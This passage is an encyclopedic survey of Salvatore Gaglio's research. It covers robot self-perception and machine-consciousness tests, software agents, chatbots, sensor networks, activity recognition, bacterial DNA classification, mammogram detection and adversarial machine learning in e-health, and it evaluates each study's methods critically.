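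The 2009 paper is less consistent. At the start, Chella and Gaglio said they were not interested in whether robots can have real phenomenal experiences. They used "artificial quale" in a "somewhat metaphorical sense", for a state that corresponds to experience, without assuming that the robot truly has any. Later, they proposed that the matching of predicted and actual images "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot". The most charitable reading is that this is still metaphorical and the claim is only about function. The paper does not discuss moral status.

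### Pain, fatigue and caresses

Gaglio later worked on a more concrete kind of inner perception, a robot's sense of its own body. *Artificial Pleasure and Pain Antagonism Mechanism in a Social Robot* (Galipó, Infantino and colleagues, 2017), with Gaglio as last author, described software for Nao, a small humanoid robot. The software was meant to register joint pain and stress, nearby people, background noise and caresses on the head, and to show how the robot was "feeling" so that it could react appropriately. In 2020, Gaglio co-wrote another paper on an artificial somatosensory system, the robot's equivalent of the body senses.

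In *Roboception and adaptation in a cognitive robot*, Augello, Gaglio and colleagues (2023) presented a more developed system, also on Nao. It reads the electric current and temperature of 25 motors, along with touch, pressure and other sensors. Small programs called "soft sensors" turn these readings into quantities that no physical instrument measures. High current becomes something like muscle pain, rising motor temperature becomes exertion, and certain touches count as a pleasant caress. The system can also reduce or block a signal, which Augello and colleagues compared to the effect of substances that the body produces or takes in.

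They called the results "roboceptions" to distinguish them from human sensations. When a roboception is far from its target value, an "urge" arises, and the robot may change how it carries out a task or stop. Their example is a dancing robot that switches to less tiring movements.

The robot learns these choices with SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm. SARSA keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how well things will go if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

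Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The number α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much future rewards count. In an invented example, a vigorous step earns 5 points for the dance but loses 1 when the motors are cool and 7 when they are hot, while a gentle step earns 3 and always loses 1. If only the immediate reward counts, the robot should learn to dance vigorously when the motors are cool (4 points against 2) and gently when they are hot (2 against −2).

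These signals change what the robot does, whereas the record does not show that second-order points do. They are a simpler kind of self-perception, however, because the robot can represent a motor temperature, which is a fact about its body, without representing any of its own perceptions. Augello and colleagues noted that their approach has much in common with predictive maintenance, in which factories monitor machines for signs of wear. They also cited earlier work holding that a designer can reproduce the functions of pain without any real sensation of it, which is the clearest statement of this point in the series.

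### Chella's work on inner speech

Chella continued to work on robot self-awareness without Gaglio. *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024) cites both the 2008 paper and a later one by Chella, Arianna Pipitone, Alain Morin and Famira Racy on developing self-awareness in robots through inner speech. Chella's book *Può un robot emozionarsi?* ("Can a robot feel emotion?") came out in 2026.

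The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti reviewed the book in *Il robot emozionato* (2026). The book centres on Pepper, a humanoid robot that produces a running commentary on its options and their consequences while it works. A model called SUSAN links this inner speech to artificial emotions, following Antonio Damasio's theory that bodily states guide decisions. In one experiment, Pepper wears a surgical mask in front of a mirror and reasons aloud that the figure is its own reflection, so the mask must be on its own face.

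Manzotti, who worked with Chella on an early manifesto for machine consciousness, praised the engineering but doubted that the commentary is an inner dialogue. Words like "me" only indicate who is speaking, much as "here" indicates where, so they cannot establish that there is a self. Manzotti saw a larger risk in moving from a description of functions to a claim about experience, but said Chella had not made that mistake and directed the warning at readers. The 2009 paper on artificial qualia is more open to this criticism.

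### Current tests

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have since proposed a more systematic way to assess such designs. Their 2023 report and 2025 journal article list features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important and that researchers can look for in a machine. Each feature counts as evidence only as far as one accepts the theory behind it. Four of the features come from higher-order theories, and the Palermo design satisfies some of these better than others.

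The proposal does well on the first indicator, which requires perception that works partly from the top down. Stored knowledge directs the system's attention, and the museum robot draws the scene it expects before checking the camera. The proposal also does well on the indicator that requires a "quality space", a smooth code in which similar things lie close together. A conceptual space is almost exactly that. However, the indicator also requires sparse coding, in which only a few units are active at once, and the Palermo space was not designed for this.

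The remaining two indicators matter most. The first requires monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise, and the second requires a system that uses that monitoring to revise its beliefs and choose its actions. A second-order point records what the robot perceived, but not how reliable the perception is. The tag that marks points as perceived or imagined comes closer to meeting the first indicator, but the 2009 paper describes no process that could detect a wrong tag. The image-matching loop discards bad hypotheses, but only about the robot's position. So the design gets most of its credit from the older work on vision, and the second-order points add little unless they also carry a measure of confidence.

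Another approach is to test whether a system's statements about itself depend on its inner states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted known concepts in the internal activity of language models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected the concepts about a fifth of the time. A robot built to the 2007 design should do far better, because a change to its stored points would change its statements about itself. But its designers would have built that link in by hand. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues treat consciousness as something the brain learns to do, and on their view a self-description wired in by engineers would lack the most important part, the learning.

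## Applied research: software agents, sensors and medicine

Only five of the 207 journal articles and conference papers on dblp's May 2024 list of Gaglio's work deal with robot self-consciousness or a robot's sense of its own body. Giuseppe Lo Re co-wrote about 60 of the 207, and Massimo Cossentino, who works on methods for designing software agents, co-wrote 21 between 2005 and 2011. About 30 deal with biology or medicine. The list omits some papers, such as *Breast Cancer Localization and Classification in Mammograms Using YoloV5* (Prinzi, Insalaco and colleagues, 2023).

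Gaglio was still publishing on medicine and with Lo Re's group in 2024. Besides that year's two breast cancer articles, the publication index researchr lists two papers with the group, one on detecting network intrusions and the other on ARTIS, software for people who have trouble understanding written text. His last paper with Cossentino dates from 2011, and his last with "chatbot" in the title from 2014, although he was still writing about storytelling robots in 2020 with two of the chatbot researchers, Agnese Augello and Giovanni Pilato. It is unclear whether he published anything in 2025 or 2026.

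### Designing software agents

A software agent is a program that works out how to reach a goal on its own. Today the term usually means a language model working through a task, but in the 2000s programmers wrote the agent's reasoning by hand. Some systems had many agents that cooperated or negotiated, which ordinary design methods could not describe well. Researchers had proposed several specialised methods, each with its own vocabulary, but none suited every project.

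Cossentino, Gaglio and colleagues split these methods, including Cossentino's own method, PASSI, into reusable "fragments" that a team could combine into a process for its own project. *A Collaborative Tool for Designing and Enacting Design Processes* describes Metameth, a program that helps a team define such a process and carry it out. Metameth is a group of agents that adapt to what the designer is doing.

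PRACTIONIST is a framework for building agents on the belief-desire-intention model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants to bring about, and intentions are what it has committed to. Suppose a coastguard agent believes that a boat is drifting and that only one helicopter is ready to fly. It wants to reach the boat and to keep a helicopter in reserve. It cannot do both, so it first decides which goal to pursue (deliberation) and then how to achieve it (means-ends reasoning).

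*Goal-Oriented Development of BDI Agents* (2006), with Gaglio as the last of six authors, gives PRACTIONIST agents an explicit model of their goals, which they use at both stages and while acting. The authors focused on goals because goals change less during a project than other descriptions of what the software should do. This line of work produced a set of tools, but the summaries of these papers do not report a test of whether teams that used the tools built better systems.

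### Chatbots in a space of words

Many chatbots of the period compared the user's sentence with stored patterns, so one that had patterns about amphorae could fail on a question about ancient jars. Pilato, Giorgio Vassallo, Augello and Gaglio wanted to give chatbots something like intuition, the ability to find a related topic when the words did not match.

They built on latent semantic analysis, a technique from around 1990. A program counts how often each word occurs in each document and stores the counts in a table A. It then approximates the table by a product of three smaller ones:

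A ≈ U S Vᵀ

S contains only the largest of the values that describe the table's structure, often a few hundred. Each word becomes a short list of numbers, or vector, and words that occur in similar documents end up close together, even if they never occur in the same one. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, u·v / (|u||v|). In an invented two-dimensional example with "jar" at (3, 1), "amphora" at (2, 1) and "ticket" at (0, 2), the cosine is 0.99 for "jar" and "amphora" but 0.32 for "jar" and "ticket".

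In *Una Comunità di Chatbot per i Beni Culturali* ("A community of chatbots for cultural heritage"), each chatbot has its own area of expertise, and users explore the community's knowledge by moving through a space of this kind. Another project added a space to Cyc, a very large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. The group built the space from Wikipedia pages and the comments attached to Cyc's concepts. This added a layer of similarity links that could help a user find existing concepts related to a new one.

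Latent semantic analysis ignores word order, so it represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. *Sentence Induced Transformations in Conceptual Spaces* (2008) represents a sentence as a series of rotations of a conceptual space's axes, triggered by the sentence's words in order. In three or more dimensions, the order of rotations generally affects the result, so the method can in principle tell the two sentences apart.

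The group called these spaces "conceptual", usually in quotation marks, and treated the axes as primitive concepts. But the axes come from word counts, and nobody chose them to stand for qualities such as hue or length. Lieto, Chella and Frixione later objected to word embeddings for much the same reason. Gaglio had worked with both kinds of space they contrasted. Language models have since replaced chatbots of this type. They also represent words as vectors, but they learn the vectors by predicting text and adjust them to the context.

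### Sensors and ambient intelligence

Gaglio's first papers with Lo Re used logical reasoning to diagnose and repair faults in computer networks. From 2005 they also worked on wireless sensor networks, in which small battery-powered devices measure things like light and temperature and send the readings by radio. *Knowledge Extraction from Environmental Data Through a Cognitive Architecture* (2008) uses the layered design from the robot vision work, with a conceptual space between the raw readings and a symbolic description of the environment.

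Sensor readings are noisy, and each one uses battery power. One of the group's solutions was a Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose an office is equally likely to be occupied or empty. A sound sensor fires 80 per cent of the time when someone is there and 20 per cent when nobody is, so it is four times as likely to fire when the office is occupied. A door sensor has rates of 90 and 30 per cent, a ratio of three. If both fire, and their errors are independent, the odds that someone is there are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent, compared with 80 per cent from the sound sensor alone. *Multi-sensor Fusion through Adaptive Bayesian Networks* (2011) proposes a system that adjusts how its sensors operate to balance this kind of gain in certainty against battery use.

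Most approaches to programming the devices need external tools to turn a description of the application into code before anyone can install it. *Interoperable real-time symbolic programming for smart environments* (2019) presents a way to program the devices while they are running. Gaglio, Lo Re and Daniele Peri were still publishing on programming such devices in 2022.

### An experiment in recognising activities

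A building that saves energy by responding to its occupants has to detect what they are doing. In *Human Activity Recognition Process Using 3-D Posture Data* (2015), Gaglio, Lo Re and Morana tried to do this with a Microsoft Kinect depth camera, one of several sensors in a prototype smart office at Palermo.

Gaglio and his colleagues recorded ten people, nine of them men and all aged 20 to 30, performing 18 activities three times each. Ten of the activities were gestures, such as clapping, and eight were actions, such as drinking or making a phone call. The researchers told participants what to do but not how to do it. They released the 540 recordings, which last about an hour altogether, as a public dataset named KARD.

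The method has four steps:

- The Kinect finds the positions of 15 body joints. The system keeps 11, measures them from the torso and scales them by the distance from neck to torso, so that a person's size and distance from the camera matter less.
- A clustering algorithm called K-means sorts the body positions into typical postures. It looks for groups that minimise E = Σⱼ Σ |f − μⱼ|², where f is a body position in group j and μⱼ is the group's average.
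- Support vector machines, which learn boundaries between classes, assign each new body position to a posture. The system then merges repeats, so a slow wave and a fast wave give the same sequence.
- A hidden Markov model for each activity estimates how likely that activity is to produce the sequence. The system picks the most likely activity, or answers "unknown" if none is likely enough.

The best version used 39 postures, five hidden states per activity and 741 support vector machines, one for each pair of postures. Gaglio and colleagues trained the system on 539 recordings and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this across the dataset. It was right 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 100 per cent for six activities and lowest, at 80 per cent, for the high throw. Using all 15 joints lowered the average by about four percentage points.

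The 95 per cent is optimistic, because the system had been trained on the same person performing the same activity, and the researchers used the same test to choose the number of postures and states. On people it had not been trained on, precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 84.8 per cent and recall (the share of each activity's examples that it recognised) was 84.5 per cent. On CAD-60, a public dataset of four people doing 12 everyday activities, the figures were 77.3 and 76.7 per cent. The group said this beat four of five earlier methods. Its recall was the highest of the six, but two of the others had higher precision.

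The recogniser ran on a small fanless computer that drew about 7 watts, and took about a second per activity. The accuracy figures, however, came from a simulation on a desktop PC. The system works best when people face the camera. It was meant for offices, but desks are a serious problem for it. When the researchers added errors to the joint positions, accuracy held up for small errors but dropped sharply for errors about the size they had seen when a desk hid someone's legs.

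Manzi, Cavallo and Dario later reported 99.8 per cent on CAD-60 in *A 3D Human Posture Approach for Activity Recognition Based on Depth Camera*, using a similar combination of clustered postures and a support vector machine. The comparison is fair only if they also tested on people who were not in the training data. The field has since moved to neural networks that learn features directly from video or joint positions, using far larger datasets. According to the University of Palermo, the laboratory that Gaglio headed there now works on distributed and federated learning for recognising complex activities.

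The 2015 paper does not list individual contributions. Gaglio's name comes first, but the three names are in alphabetical order, as in many of his papers with Lo Re.

### Classifying bacteria from fragments of DNA

The biology papers come mainly from Gaglio's work with Alfonso Urso, Riccardo Rizzo and others at the CNR's Palermo institute. In the late 2000s they used self-organising maps, neural networks that place similar items near one another, to explore collections of molecules and to group bacteria. They also built expert systems that suggested which steps to take in a data analysis.

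By 2018 the group was using deep learning. In *Deep learning models for bacteria taxonomic classification of metagenomic data*, Fiannaca, La Paglia and colleagues (2018) wanted to identify bacteria in a mixed sample, such as one from the human gut, without growing them in a laboratory. Sequencing such a sample produces short fragments of DNA, called reads, but does not show which species each came from. Biologists often use one gene, 16S, to tell bacteria apart because parts of it vary a good deal between them.

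Fiannaca and colleagues took 1,000 real 16S sequences from a public database, covering ten species in each of 100 genera. They then used software to simulate about 28,000 reads for each of two sequencing techniques, with each read around 250 letters long and with realistic errors. Shotgun reads come from anywhere in the gene, while amplicon reads come from one highly variable region. They used simulated reads because they knew of no real dataset in which every read had a known source.

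They turned each read into numbers by counting its "words" of k letters. For k = 3, the read ACGTAC contains ACG, CGT, GTA and TAC. DNA has four letters, so there are 4ᵏ possible words, or 16,384 for k = 7. The group trained two networks to predict the genus from these counts: a convolutional network, which scans its input for local patterns, and a deep belief network, which first learns a compressed version of the data. They compared both networks with the standard tool, the RDP classifier, after training it on the same reads.

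| Accuracy at genus level, k = 7 for the networks | Amplicon reads | Shotgun reads |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Deep belief network | 91.4% | 81.3% |
| RDP classifier | 83.8% | 80.4% |

Longer words greatly improved the scores but made training slower. With k = 3, the convolutional network scored only 51 per cent on amplicon reads and 17 per cent on shotgun reads. At k = 7, each of the ten rounds of the test took almost seven hours for the convolutional network and more than ten for the deep belief network.

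The networks did clearly better than the standard tool on amplicon reads, but the test was easier than a real sample would be because all 1,000 sequences came from one large group of bacteria, the Proteobacteria. A network trained on one kind of read also did poorly on the other. Each gene supplied about 28 reads, and the researchers do not say whether they kept reads from the same gene together when they divided the data for training and testing. If they did not, all three methods were tested on genes that had also supplied training reads.

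*DL-TODA* (2023) gives what is evidently this study too much credit by calling it the first to use deep learning to classify DNA sequences, since Rizzo, Urso and two colleagues had published a deep learning method for DNA in 2016. *DL-TODA* also describes a later network that handled 2,768 genera. Counting words discards most of the information about their order. *A toolbox of machine learning software to support microbiome analysis* (2023) describes LookingGlass, a language model for DNA reads that takes order into account. *PC-mer* (2024) still uses a simpler method, converting each sequence into a vector and passing it to conventional classifiers such as logistic regression.

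In this study, Fiannaca and colleagues credit Gaglio with project conception, system design and discussion, but not with implementation or writing.

### Finding breast cancer in mammograms

Gaglio's recent medical work is mostly with Francesco Prinzi and Salvatore Vitabile. In *A Yolo-Based Model for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms* (2023, in print 2024), Prinzi, Insalaco and colleagues used YOLO, a neural network that finds objects in an image in a single pass. They trained it on two public collections and then on 278 mammograms from Palermo's university hospital, in which radiologists had marked 307 lesions. More than a third of the lesions were asymmetries or distortions, which are harder to spot than masses.

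The model found 59 per cent of the lesions, and 73 per cent of the areas it marked were lesions. Training it first on the public images raised its average precision from 0.561 to 0.621, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms. The group also produced heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network. In a trial on 50 images with 56 lesions, the model alone missed 15 and raised 19 false alarms. With the heat maps, the misses fell to four but the false alarms rose to 34.

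Prinzi and colleagues presented both outputs as aids for a radiologist, who would still make the decision. The trial included no healthy mammograms, so it does not show how many false alarms the system would raise in screening, where most women have no cancer. The main test was also not fully independent, because the researchers chose the best version of the model using flipped and rotated copies of the test images. The paper does not list each author's role.

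### Attacks on AI, and AI against attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in e-Health*, presented at the Italian AI association's 2021 conference, Gaglio, Giammanco and colleagues (2022) studied an automatic system for prescriptions. They developed an algorithm that finds changes to a patient's record that would lead the system to the wrong decision. In tests on real clinical records, very small changes were highly likely to succeed. High accuracy in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe when someone has a reason to deceive it, for instance to obtain a drug.

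Andrea Giammanco later wrote a doctoral thesis on manipulated inputs, *Methods for Computing Effective Perturbations in Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2024). It lists Gaglio as tutor and Lo Re as co-tutor, which is clearer evidence of Gaglio's role in this research than the order of names on the papers.

The group has also applied machine learning to computer security. In 2018 Gaglio co-wrote two papers on detecting malicious software. The 2024 paper, *Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, concerns systems that watch a network for signs of attack. Ensemble learning combines the predictions of several models, so that one model's mistake need not decide the outcome. The paper's seven authors are again listed alphabetically.
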